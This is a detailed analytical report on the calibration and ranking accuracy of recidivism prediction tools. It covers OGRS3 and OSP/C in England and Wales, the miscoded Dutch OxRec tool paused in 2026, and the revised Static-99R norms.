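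The main group, called the starts, was 81,258 people who began supervision in the community between July and December 2018, either as their sentence or on release from prison. The researchers followed each person for two years and took the outcomes from a copy of the Police National Computer made on 2 November 2022, which left about two years for offences committed late in the follow-up to result in a conviction. They ran the same tests on a second group, the caseload, which was all 189,097 people under supervision on 30 June 2018.

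The researchers measured how well each predictor ranked people using Harrell's C, which can use data from people who leave the study early. For example, someone imprisoned for burglary after six months can still be compared with people who committed a violent offence within those six months. A score of 0.639 or more counted as acceptable, 0.714 or more as good and 0.785 or more as excellent. These thresholds are lower than statisticians often set, because recidivism tools rarely score above 0.8.

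The calibration measure was the observed odds of reoffending divided by the predicted odds. A ratio above 1 means the tool underpredicted reoffending.

| Odds ratio | Grade, if the gap is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| 0.801 to 1.249 | Well calibrated |
| 0.667 to 0.800, or 1.250 to 1.499 | Small miscalibration |
| 0.572 to 0.666, or 1.500 to 1.749 | Moderate miscalibration |
| 0.499 to 0.571, or 1.750 to 1.999 | Large miscalibration |
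| 0.500 or less, or 2.000 or more | Very large miscalibration |

(The bottom two rows overlap very slightly in the original.)

Odds ratios allow the same scale to be used for common and rare offences. A tool that predicts 50% passes if the true rate is between about 44% and 56%, and a tool that predicts 1% passes if the true rate is between about 0.8% and 1.25%. A scale in percentage points would hide the fact that a one-point error is trivial for OGRS3 but serious for OSP/C.

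The scale also grades any gap that is not statistically significant as "well calibrated", so for small groups the grade often means only that there were too few people to detect a problem. Among men aged 21 to 24 with a sexual offence on record, OSP/C predicted about 9 contact sexual reoffenders and there were 15. The odds ratio was about 1.6, but with only 570 men in the group the gap was not significant, and OSP/C was graded well calibrated.

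### Results for people starting supervision

| Tool | Predicted | Observed | Odds ratio | Calibration grade | Harrell's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | 50.3% | 46.5% | 0.86 | Well calibrated | 0.736 |
| OVP1 | 36.9% | 36.7% | 0.99 | Well calibrated | 0.709 |
| RSR SNSV, short version | 1.63% | 1.68% | 1.03 | Well calibrated | 0.761 |
| RSR SNSV, with OASys | 2.00% | 2.23% | 1.12 | Well calibrated | 0.751 |
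| OSP/C | 1.05% | 2.16% | 2.09 | Very large miscalibration | 0.676 |
| OSP/I | 0.84% | 1.50% | 1.80 | Large miscalibration | 0.857 |
| RSR | 1.76% | 2.19% | 1.26 | Small miscalibration | 0.752 |

OSP/I is the clearest case of a tool that ranks people very well and still gets the rates wrong.

OGRS3 passes, but "well calibrated" is a generous description. It predicted about 3,000 more reoffenders than there were among the 77,870 people it scored. The error was largest in the "high" band (50% to 74%), where it matters for supervision. OGRS3 predicted that 62.5% of that band would reoffend and 56.2% did, which counts as a small miscalibration on the study's own scale.

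Some of that overprediction may not be real, because two features of the study lower the observed rates. First, the observed rates, unlike Harrell's C, make no allowance for people who went back to prison partway, so someone recalled in the second month counts as not having reoffended. About 10% of the starts left the study early in this way when the outcome was any offence. Leaving them out would raise the observed rate for OGRS3 to between 51% and 52%, slightly above its prediction. Second, the follow-up overlapped with the pandemic. The researchers chose 2018 to avoid it, but a two-year follow-up from the second half of 2018 ends between July and December 2020, so every follow-up included at least three months of it.

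Both features make the results for OSP/C more worrying, since a fuller count, or more time for convictions, would add to the reoffending that it missed. The companion study, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* (Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), cites a median of 769 days from offence to conviction in sexual cases, so a man who committed such an offence in late 2020 might well have had no conviction by November 2022.

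### Results by sex, age and ethnicity

The Ministry of Justice's technical appendix, *Revalidation* (2024), gives observed rates and errors for each group, which are enough to calculate the predictions. Each cell below gives the predicted percentage, then the observed one.

| Group | OGRS3 | OVP1 | RSR SNSV, short | OSP/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 46.0 / 40.5 | 23.8 / 27.5 | 0.85 / 0.57 | No score |
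| Men | 51.0 / 47.4 | 38.8 / 38.0 | 1.75 / 1.85 | 1.05 / 2.16 |
| Aged 18 to 20 | 55.2 / 52.7 | 43.8 / 40.4 | 2.60 / 3.44 | 1.45 / 5.26 |
| Aged 25 to 29 | 55.6 / 49.5 | 40.4 / 40.5 | 2.03 / 2.08 | 1.56 / 2.70 |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 28.9 / 30.9 | 25.7 / 25.4 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 1.69 |
| Asian | 43.3 / 39.8 | 30.4 / 29.3 | 1.22 / 1.47 | 1.19 / 2.03 |
| Black | 51.8 / 49.0 | 37.0 / 35.1 | 1.70 / 2.66 | 1.27 / 4.01 |
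| Mixed | 57.2 / 53.5 | 40.7 / 40.7 | 2.08 / 3.30 | 1.36 / 1.96 |
| White | 52.8 / 48.9 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 1.74 / 1.64 | 1.02 / 2.10 |

OGRS3's errors in predicting general reoffending are similar in size for every ethnic group, between 2.7 and 3.9 points. PATTERN does worse, because its general tables overpredict for Black people compared with white people. For serious violence, the results are similar in the two countries. The short RSR SNSV tool gave Black and white people almost the same average risk, but 2.66% of the Black group and 1.64% of the white group had a proven offence. The tool still passes overall because white people make up nearly three quarters of the sample. As with PATTERN's violence tables, biased policing could explain some or all of the gap.

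For women, OVP1 predicted too little broad violence, while RSR SNSV predicted 50% more serious violence than occurred. The total RSR's errors were largest for young people and for Black and Mixed groups. It predicted that 1.8% of Black people would reoffend, but 3.2% did.

Some of the OSP/C figures rest on very few reoffenders. Only 10 of the 190 men aged 18 to 20 and 15 of the 374 Black men reoffended. OSP/I has the same problem. The tool predicted that about three of the 823 Asian, Black and Mixed men would have a proven images offence, and none did.

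The ranking figures also vary between groups but are harder to interpret. OGRS3's C was 0.773 for women, 0.730 for men, and 0.677 for people aged 18 to 20. The score uses age, so people of about the same age are harder to rank even if every estimate is right.

### Offence-free time

The caseload results show how quickly a correct score goes out of date. Offence-free time is the number of whole months someone has spent in the community without a proven reoffence. Of people offence-free for less than three months, 43% reoffended in the next two years, compared with 20% of those offence-free for a year or more. People at high risk tend to reoffend early and leave the group, and those who remain also become less likely to reoffend over time.

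OGRS3 and OVP1 do not account for the time a person has spent offence-free. The newer tools do, and RSR SNSV lowers a person's estimated risk for each offence-free month up to 36. HMPPS had not put three of the newer tools in this table, OGRS4/G, OGP2 and OVP2, into use.

| Tool | Uses offence-free time | Starts: predicted / observed | Caseload: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | No | 50.3 / 46.5 | 44.5 / 32.8 |
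| OGRS4/G | Yes | 51.4 / 46.5 | 38.3 / 32.8 |
| OGP2 | Yes | 55.9 / 57.4 | 39.1 / 35.9 |
| OVP1 | No | 36.9 / 36.7 | 29.2 / 21.1 |
| OVP2 | Yes | 37.0 / 36.7 | 24.1 / 21.1 |
| RSR SNSV, short version | Yes | 1.63 / 1.68 | 1.20 / 1.24 |

OVP1 was almost exactly right for people starting supervision but 8 points too high for the caseload. OGRS3 was 17 points too high for people in its "high" band. The harm is limited because HMPPS normally calculates these two scores once, when someone enters the community, and only RSR is meant for use partway through a sentence. But a year-old OGRS3 score will be much too high for deciding whether to relax someone's supervision.

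Repeating the assessment is the other way to keep a score current. Howard and Dixon studied 196,493 offenders and found that OVP scores from the latest assessment predicted violence better than those from the first. Reassessment takes staff time, whereas a computer can count offence-free months without an interview. Howard and Dixon also note that assessors often failed to meet the required frequency and quality.

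### Why OGRS3 lasted and OSP/C did not

OGRS3's data are older than OSP/C's, so the age of the data can't be the main explanation. I think the main explanation is the breadth of the outcome. OGRS3 predicts any offence, so if people commit fewer burglaries and more of something else, many of the same people still reoffend and the total may hardly change. OSP/C predicts a narrow and rare group of offences, and the makeup of that group changed.

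Emeagi and colleagues attribute the change to the law and the internet. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 created offences such as inciting a child to engage in sexual activity, and a 2015 Act added sexual communication with a child. Offenders often commit these offences online without meeting the child, and the researchers call them indirect contact offences. In its guidance, HMPPS instructed staff to score them as contact offences, on the theory that they were attempts at physical contact. OSP/C was developed and previously validated on data from before these offences became common.

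In the caseload, 1.37% of men with a sexual offence on record had a proven contact sexual reoffence, compared with the 0.95% that OSP/C predicted. About half of those reoffenders had committed an indirect offence against a child. If only direct contact counts, the rate is 0.73%, below the prediction. Among all men with a sexual offence on record, the share with an indirect child offence rose from 13% in 2018 to 19% in 2022.

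The new offences also made the ranking less accurate. OSP/C had a C of 0.784 for contact offences against adults, 0.666 for direct contact with children and 0.596 for indirect offences. The researchers then fitted models to see which past offences predicted which new ones, and past offences mostly predicted new ones of the same type. Earlier contact offences against adults raised the chance of another one but lowered the chance of an indirect offence against a child. OSP/C counts both kinds of past offence towards a single score, so men whose record made an indirect offence less likely could be ranked as high risk for it.

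The companion study describes OSP/C as well calibrated overall, which seems to contradict the main study. The companion study uses only the caseload, where the odds ratio is about 1.4, a small miscalibration on the main study's scale. Among the starts, the odds ratio is 2.09. The caseload looks better because 44% of its men had been offence-free for a year or more. OSP/C doesn't account for offence-free time, so these men's lower risk partly offsets its underprediction.

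The timing is also awkward. HMPPS adopted OSP/C in 2021 to replace an older tool, Risk Matrix 2000, after a study by Howard and Wakeling found that it ranked men better, with a C of 0.763. That study did not report predicted rates against observed ones. The men in the 2018 cohort were already reoffending at twice the predicted rate three years before the tool went live, so a calibration check on recent data might have caught the problem before adoption. (Sexual reoffending tools have needed rescaling in other countries as well.)

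OSP/C accounts for only part of RSR's shortfall. About 330 of the people starting supervision had a proven contact sexual reoffence, and about 200 of them, nearly all men, had no previous sexual offence on record. OSP/C gives no score to people without one, so RSR counts their risk of a sexual offence as zero. Their individual risk is low (0.27% over two years), but there are 75,000 of them.

### The repair

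Emeagi and colleagues tested two modified tools. OSP/DC counts and predicts only direct contact offences, against adults or children. OSP/IIC extends OSP/I to cover both indecent images and indirect contact with children.

C rose from 0.664 for OSP/C on the old outcome to 0.743 for OSP/DC on the new one. Almost all of the increase came from removing indirect offences from the outcome. When both tools predicted direct contact offences, the C values of their banded versions differed by an average of 0.0006. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the new version is still worth having because the offences staff count would then match those the tool predicts.

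OSP/IIC is a larger improvement. It predicted indirect contact offences better than OSP/C or OSP/I in all 1,000 resampled versions of the data. About 120 of the 14,869 men in OSP/I's low band committed an images or indirect offence, compared with about 55 of the 12,783 men in OSP/IIC's low band.

The change the researchers call recalibration alters which offences go into the score and which ones the score predicts, but it does not correct any percentages. They compared the versions by C and by observed reoffending in each risk band, and neither shows whether the percentages that feed into RSR are now right. They also chose the new grouping after studying the same men they tested it on, so a later cohort would be a fairer test.

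They gave HMPPS three options: keep the tools and warn staff about the offences that OSP/C predicts badly, adopt the two new versions, or adopt OSP/DC and build a third tool for indirect offences alone. The Ministry of Justice's web page for the research, *Actuarial prediction of sexual reoffending*, lists a policy addendum that was to announce the decision.

### The replacements that stayed on the shelf

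Around 2009, the Ministry's analysts used data from 2005 to 2008 to build four successors to the general and violence tools. OGRS4/G and OGP2 predict any offence, and OGRS4/V and OVP2 predict violence. HMPPS had still not put any of them into use when the 2024 study came out. The reason given is "operational resource pressures".

For people starting supervision, this made less difference than one might expect. Despite its newer data, OGRS4/G ranked them no better than OGRS3 (C of 0.737 against 0.736) and overpredicted by more. OVP2 ranked people a little better than OVP1 (0.720 against 0.709).

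The larger loss was in coverage, because OGRS4/V needs no OASys assessment and could have given a violence score to the 45% of people who had none. It predicted a rate of 33.6% against an observed 28.6%, but its C was 0.742. Subtracting about 0.24 from everyone's log-odds would remove most of the error, which is much less work than building a new tool. The other loss was offence-free time, which all four successors take into account.

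Craik and colleagues recommended adopting the existing successors or developing new tools that do the same things. HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance* (March 2026) stresses the importance of staff using the Ministry's predictors, so errors in them still affect decisions about individuals. Like PATTERN's reviews, the 2024 study used scores that researchers calculated afterwards, so it could not have caught a fault in the software that probation staff use.

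## OxRec in the Netherlands, miscoded from 2018 and paused in 2026

Dutch probation staff used a miscoded version of the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) for about seven years. The tool's formula and validation had been published, but the software did not apply the formula correctly, and nobody noticed until government inspectors read the code in 2025. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), concluded that OxRec had not given a correct prediction since staff began using it in 2018, by which it meant that every percentage differed at least slightly from the one the published formula gives.

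### From Swedish prisons to Dutch courts

Researchers at the University of Oxford published OxRec in 2016. They had built it from the records of 37,100 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, using Cox regression, a method that models how quickly people reoffend as well as whether they do. Each fact about a person adds to or subtracts from a score, and a formula turns the score into a probability:

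chance of reoffending = 1 − S^(e^score)

S is the share of people with a score of zero who have not reoffended by the end of the period. It sets the general level of risk, as the intercept does in a logistic model. In the violence version, being a woman takes 1.364 off the score and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The model therefore predicts that women reoffend violently at about a quarter of the rate of otherwise identical men (e^−1.364 = 0.26), and that people who misuse drugs do so at about one and a half times the rate of otherwise identical people who don't.

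Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands, and the Dutch refer to them together as the probation service. Its staff advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment or a ban on visiting some place would lower the risk of a new offence. They work through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, such as housing, money and addiction, and then answer OxRec's 13 multiple-choice questions. The software shows the chance of any reoffending and of violent reoffending within one and two years, and sorts the two-year figures into categories:

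| Reoffending within two years | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | Under 30% | 30% to 49% | 50% or more |
| Violent offence | Under 10% | 10% to 29% | 30% or more |

OxRec's results go into the report that the judge, the prosecutor and the person concerned receive. Staff used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

Before adopting the tool, the service asked its developers to test it on Dutch data. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation from 2011 and 2012 for two years. OxRec had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and it predicted far more reoffending than occurred. The developers lowered everyone's predicted risk with a single adjustment and kept the Swedish weights.

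This followed a fixed three-step procedure set out in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first apply the original model unchanged. If it does badly, they update the general level of risk and rescale the score, and they re-estimate individual weights only if that fails. In England, OxRec was wrong in the other direction. Of 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area, 43% reoffended violently within two years, about 20 percentage points more than it predicted. Some of that gap arose because the English study counted people whom the police suspected of violence, while the Swedish one counted only convictions.

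So the developers were right that OxRec's predicted level of risk had to be reset for each country, but this recalibration could not restore the ranking accuracy that OxRec lost between Sweden and the Netherlands. The Swedish study covered only prisoners and the Dutch study only offenders, but the probation service then also used the tool to score suspects who had not been convicted.

### What the inspectors found in the code

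The inspectors compared the source code, its version history and the design documents with the published formula. They found three faults, all present since 2018.

First, the programmers had swapped OxRec's two formulas, one for people who have been in detention and one for people who have not. The formulas need to differ because the two groups reoffend at different rates. According to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), nearly half of Dutch ex-prisoners come back into contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people who did community service or were under probation supervision.

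The second fault was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. On its own this would have given those people the wrong formula. Because of the swap, they got the right one:

| Person | Formula that should apply | Formula the software used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Not detained | Detained | Too high |
| Detained for under six months | Detained | Detained | Unaffected by the two faults |
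| Detained for six months or more | Detained | Not detained | Too low |

The order of repairs therefore matters, because fixing the swap while leaving the six-month rule in place would move people with short stays in detention from the right formula to the wrong one.

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse. For any reoffending, the published weight is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. If the score enters the formula without further scaling, this lowers the predicted rate of reoffending by about 6%. Someone with a 50% risk would be scored at 48%, which puts them in the medium category instead of the high one. The error is small, but it affected everyone whom staff recorded as misusing drugs.

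The inspectors also criticised deliberate choices by the developers and the service. The original OxRec asked about migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service dropped the first because the Dutch constitution forbids unequal treatment by ethnicity, and the Dutch study had no data on the second. The software therefore gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one, and assumed that no one had severe mental illness. Researchers often fill in missing inputs this way when they test a model on a whole population, since the errors roughly average out. Beaudry and colleagues did so in England for education, income and severe mental illness. But in a report about one man with psychosis, the errors can't average out, and the software underestimates his risk.

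Eleven of the 13 remaining inputs also had new definitions. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch definition also includes voluntary work and looking after one's children. If those activities reduce the risk of reoffending less than paid work does, the Swedish weight for employment lowers these people's scores too much. Fazel and colleagues acknowledged that the new definitions might have contributed to the lower AUC.

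### Why the published validation did not help

The AUC of 0.68 applies to the formula as the developers calculated it from research data. The service's programmers then coded the formula into their own system, and nobody measured how well that system's output predicted reoffending. Repeating the 2019 study every year would not have exposed the swap, because the researchers would have used the correct formula each time.

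Even a study of the scores that staff saw could have missed the error. If the two formulas differ only in the general level of risk, swapping them would not change an AUC calculated separately for ex-prisoners and for everyone else. The overall predicted rate could also look right, because overprediction in one group could offset underprediction in the other. A reviewer would have had to wait two years for the outcomes, then compare predicted and observed rates in each group.

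From the first day, a programmer could have run a much easier test by inventing a dozen people, calculating their risks from the published formula and comparing the results with the software's. Any invented prisoner with a two-year sentence would have shown the error. The Inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect such a mistake, and that no person or committee was responsible for maintaining its risk tools.

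### Where the 21% comes from

To measure the effect of the miscoding, the inspectors ran a simulation that calculated the risk for every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million in all, both as the developers intended and as the service's software did it.

| Share of combinations | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
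| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average shortfall where too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average excess where too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

Some errors for any reoffending exceeded 15 percentage points. Errors for violent reoffending were smaller because its formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike. With an average error, an ex-prisoner with an intended risk of 52% would be shown a risk of about 47% and classed as medium instead of high. A suspect with an intended risk of 27% would be shown a risk of about 33% and classed as medium instead of low.

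The first column is the source of the most widely repeated figure in the affair, that OxRec put 21% of people in the wrong category. But the simulated cases do not reflect a real population, because the method in the report's appendix counts each combination once, however rare. Half of the combinations are therefore women, who made up 7% of the Swedish sample. High and low incomes count equally, though 1% of the Swedish sample had a high income and 53% had a low one. Severe mental illness, which 3% of the Swedish prisoners had, is also far too common in the simulation.

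The direction of the error is just as uncertain. The swap made predictions too low for people detained for six months or longer, who fall under three of the four options for time in detention. That may be why the predicted risk was too low in 75% of the combinations. But only about 30% of people in the Swedish sample had been detained that long, and the Dutch probation service also scores many people who have never been detained, for whom the swap made predictions too high. Among the people staff actually scored, OxRec may have overestimated the risk of any reoffending more often than it underestimated it.

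Another problem with the comparison is that the "intended" calculation appears to include migration background, since the inspectors count its omission among the errors. If so, some of the 21% would be differences from a version of OxRec that the service could not lawfully have used.

Public accounts of the figure omitted these limits. The Inspectorate's own press release, which Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reproduces, described it as an incorrect assessment in about a quarter of the service's recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time.

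Seena Fazel, one of the developers, replied in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the errors arose when the local system's software was written, without the developers' involvement. That is true of the swap and the drug weight. Fazel also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because the team had revised the model for the Netherlands. Each side is partly right, since the developers adjusted the general level of risk to fit Dutch data but kept the Swedish weights. Fazel argued that leaving out severe mental illness hardly matters because at most 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition. That is true on average, but the omission does matter for the people who have one.

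Fazel's last argument was a rival simulation of 100,000 people, in which predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. If those people resembled a real caseload, this is a better method than counting every combination once. But Fazel did not specify which outcome the 1% covered or whether errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the Inspectorate's results for any reoffending, the average error is about 5.2 points regardless of direction, but 2.1 points if opposite errors cancel out. For violence, it is 0.9 points regardless of direction. The two simulations may therefore be consistent.

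The inspectors point out that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so it presumably still has the answers that staff entered. With those answers, it could recalculate the category for each past case and count the people whose category was wrong, as the US consultants did for PATTERN. It could also check whether people scored before 2024 went on to reoffend.

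### Did the wrong scores change anyone's sentence?

The inspectors did not study how the errors affected the service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. They found that the final judgement by staff matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, though some of those staff would have reached the same view without it. Researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and a person's offence history influenced the final judgement most, and that for violence OxRec had the most influence.

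The service's guidance described OxRec as a support for professional judgement, but some of its training gave the tool more weight. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that a probation officer who thought a risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was one or two points from the next category, and adjust their judgement accordingly. OxRec's errors averaged about five points, so a gap of one or two points was meaningless. The software also showed OxRec's result immediately before asking for a final judgement, which the inspectors thought could sway staff towards that result.

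The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec result. All of them cite the prediction for any reoffending, where the errors were larger. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so the total is higher.

The state secretary for justice called the errors regrettable but argued that nobody could establish afterwards whether they had changed any advice. The government's formal response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), explains that the advice rests on human judgement, which no one can reconstruct. This argument is sound for a single report, but it does not rule out finding the people whose category was wrong and whose probation officer agreed with it, and reading their files.

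A member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm, and the government said no (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, 2026). That answer is weak evidence when nobody has looked for such cases. Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, told the television programme Nieuwsuur that early releases or longer sentences were possible but very unlikely.

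### The neighbourhood and income dispute

By 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had raised a separate objection to OxRec, arguing in a Dutch legal journal that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The score measures how deprived a person's area is, and people with a migration background are concentrated in some areas, so it can stand in for ethnicity, which the service had removed.

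The service replied, in an article that Fazel co-wrote, that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The responsible minister told parliament that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by origin. The Inspectorate found that neither had explained why the score could not be a proxy for ethnicity.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, later published a test for such cases. It treats both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only if it can show, among other things, that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had never compared OxRec with a version without neighbourhood and income. Its 2020 defence also weakens its case, because an input with a minimal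 effect can hardly improve predictions substantially. The inspectors concluded that the current use of OxRec was unlawful.

In answers to parliament in March 2026, state secretary Van Bruggen agreed that neighbourhood and income are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring them could make predictions less realistic. The service will remove the two factors only if its investigation finds that the unequal treatment is unjustified. Westerik told Nieuwsuur that in 2020 there was enough scientific evidence to treat both as relevant.

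The service needs to know how much the two inputs add to a model that already includes age, offence history, employment and drug misuse, because an input can be related to reoffending without improving the prediction. It can find out by fitting the model to Dutch data with and without the two inputs and comparing the AUC and calibration. It should also test for differential prediction by migration background, as the PATTERN reviewers do by race and ethnicity.

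Retraining could make this dispute harder. The developers estimated the weights for neighbourhood and income in a model that also included migration background, so those weights exclude whatever migration background explained by itself. If researchers retrain the model without it, neighbourhood and income may take over part of its effect and become stronger proxies for it. The inspectors recommend retraining as the correct way to drop an input. That is statistically correct, but the service would then have to repeat the test for unequal treatment on the new weights.

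### Seven months from warning to pause

In July 2025 the inspectors told the boards of the three probation organisations about their first findings and warned them about the risks of using OxRec. The boards started work on the software, the legally required data protection assessments and a programme to manage their algorithms. That autumn the service corrected the swapped formulas. The Inspectorate delivered its final report in December and published it on 12 February 2026, the same day the service paused OxRec. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the July warning and the pause.

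The government's letter mentions "some" adjustments to the software but names only the swap. It doesn't specify whether the service also corrected the six-month rule, which matters a great deal for people with short stays in detention, for the reason given above.

A member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. Van Bruggen replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026) that a pause affects the daily work of many staff, who needed new working arrangements to keep up the quality of their advice, and that an earlier date was not feasible. The service also had to coordinate with prosecutors, courts and prisons. The Inspectorate had recommended a pause only if the service could not repair the faults quickly, and acknowledged that it had not studied the consequences of stopping.

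Pausing a tool that is part of every report takes preparation, which explains why the service kept OxRec running. But it could have taken easier steps in the meantime, such as telling staff and judges which groups' scores were too high and which were too low. Van Bruggen did not say whether it had. An internal ministry note from a week before the pause, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), describes the service's advice as influencing decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

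During the pause, staff still estimate the risk of reoffending, using the questionnaire and a colleague's review. Nobody has published evidence on whether these estimates are better or worse than the faulty tool's.

### Three tools that stayed in use

The service did not pause Static-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the three tools it uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Static-99R scores mostly fixed facts such as age and past convictions, and the other two are described earlier. The inspectors found no coding errors in these tools, but they did find that the software does not combine the results when staff use more than one tool, as the manuals require. Staff have to do this themselves, and the Bureau of Prisons' experience with PATTERN suggests that such manual work often goes wrong.

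The evidence that these tools work in the Netherlands is thin. Only Static-99R has been validated there, using data from 1995 to 2002 on men in prisons and treatment institutions. The researchers found an AUC of 0.74 but did not test calibration, so nobody knows whether Dutch men labelled "high risk" reoffend at the rate the label implies. The tools' labels are also hard to compare, because "high" begins at a risk of 19.6% on Static-99R, but at 50% for any offence and 30% for violence on OxRec. For Static-99R, staff see only the label, not the percentage.

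### Since the pause

The service intends to bring OxRec back after it has carried out all the recommendations, including a full check of the software. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, listed the tool as "in development" on 16 February 2026. It also noted that the Dutch validation was being repeated and that the service had carried out a data protection assessment. When the report came out, the service and the Inspectorate still disagreed on whether OxRec counts as an AI system under EU law. The answer affects the rules it will have to meet from 2030.

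The government promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026. By early December there was no public sign of the update or a restart. The new validation will give a more recent AUC and level of risk for the formula. Someone will still have to run test cases through the screens that staff use to check whether the software now follows that formula, and repeat the check after every change to the code.

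## Static-99R and RoC*RoI, rescaled as reoffending changed

Static-99R, one of the three tools that stayed in use in the Netherlands, has kept the same ten items since 2009, but its developers revised the meaning of the total score in 2016 and again in 2021. A man convicted of a sexual offence gets points for earlier sexual convictions, for other violence and for victims who were strangers, unrelated to him or male. He gains a point if he is under 35, loses one if he is 40 to 59 and loses three if he is 60 or older. A 45-year-old who has lived with a partner, has one earlier sexual conviction and attacked a woman he had never met loses one point for his age and gains one for the conviction, one because the victim was unrelated to him and one because she was a stranger. His total is 2, the middle score.

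An evaluator converts that 2 into a risk using the norms, a table showing what share of men with each score were charged with or convicted of a new sexual offence within a set period. According to Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules*, the developers publish the norms separately from the scoring rules because they expect to update the norms often and the rules rarely.

### How the norms changed

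The first version of the tool, Static-99, had norms from 1,208 Canadian and British men, most of them released in the 1970s. By 2008 the developers had found that men in newer samples reoffended less than those norms predicted. Static-99 also overpredicted for older men, because its only age item was a point for being under 25. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* describes how the developers used 8,390 men from 24 samples to set new age weights, producing Static-99R. The new weights hardly improved how well the tool ranked men by risk, but they brought the predicted rates for older men much closer to the observed rates.

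Its 2009 norms came as several tables because reoffending varied with how the men in each sample were selected. "Routine" samples included nearly everyone from a prison or probation system. "High-risk/high-need" samples contained men whom staff had already identified as dangerous, for instance when choosing men for intensive treatment. *Alice In Actuarial-Land* (Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues, 2010) compared the norms for a hypothetical 62-year-old with several convictions for violent rape. The original Static-99 norms put his five-year risk at 39%. On Static-99R, his age lowered his score from 7 to 4, and his risk was 8.7% on the routine table, 12.3% on a table for men selected for treatment and 20.1% on the high-risk table.

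Hanson, Thornton and colleagues (2016) compared 21 studies in *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* and dropped the treatment table because they lacked evidence that the men it covered were a distinct group. They also left out the Bridgewater sample, 466 men whom Massachusetts had assessed for commitment and released between 1957 and 1986. *The 2015 Static-99R* objects that this shrank the high-risk group and widened the margins of error, and proposes keeping the 2009 high-risk rates for commitment cases. But a narrow margin of error is not much help in assessing a man due for release now if the reoffending rate comes from men released up to half a century earlier.

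The 2021 norms added men from California and New Jersey to the routine table, which is now based on 7,244 men in 12 samples. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* summarises the change. The five-year rate fell from 5.6% to 4.6% for a score of 2 and from 20.5% to 17.6% for a score of 6. The odds fell by 19% and 17% respectively, so the update was very nearly the uniform intercept shift described at the start of this report.

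The invented man's score of 4 has had this history:

| Five-year rate for a score of 4 | 2009 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine table | 8.7% | about 11% | 9.2% |
| High-risk table | 20.1% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

(The 2016 routine figure is interpolated from the rates for 2 and 6.) The routine rate rose and then fell while reoffending was declining, so the norms depend on which samples the developers include as well as on how much men reoffend.

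### Steady ranking, unsteady rates

Each extra point on Static-99R multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.45 in both the 2016 and the 2021 routine tables. This relative risk, the risk at one score compared with the risk at another, varied no more than expected by chance across the 12 samples behind the 2021 norms. The general level of risk varied far more. Among the samples used to build Static-99R, prisoners in Austria and offenders in North Dakota had the same average Static-99 score, 2.7. Within five years, 2.0% of the Austrians and 10.7% of the North Dakotans had reoffended sexually, though each group had only about 150 men.

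Austria counted convictions and North Dakota counted charges, but such differences do not explain the variation across samples in general. In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism*, Helmus (2021) gives unmeasured risk factors, such as sexual preoccupation or hostility to supervision, as the most likely explanation. If one prison system holds more men with these problems, reoffending will be higher there at every score, though men with higher scores may still reoffend more often than men with lower ones.

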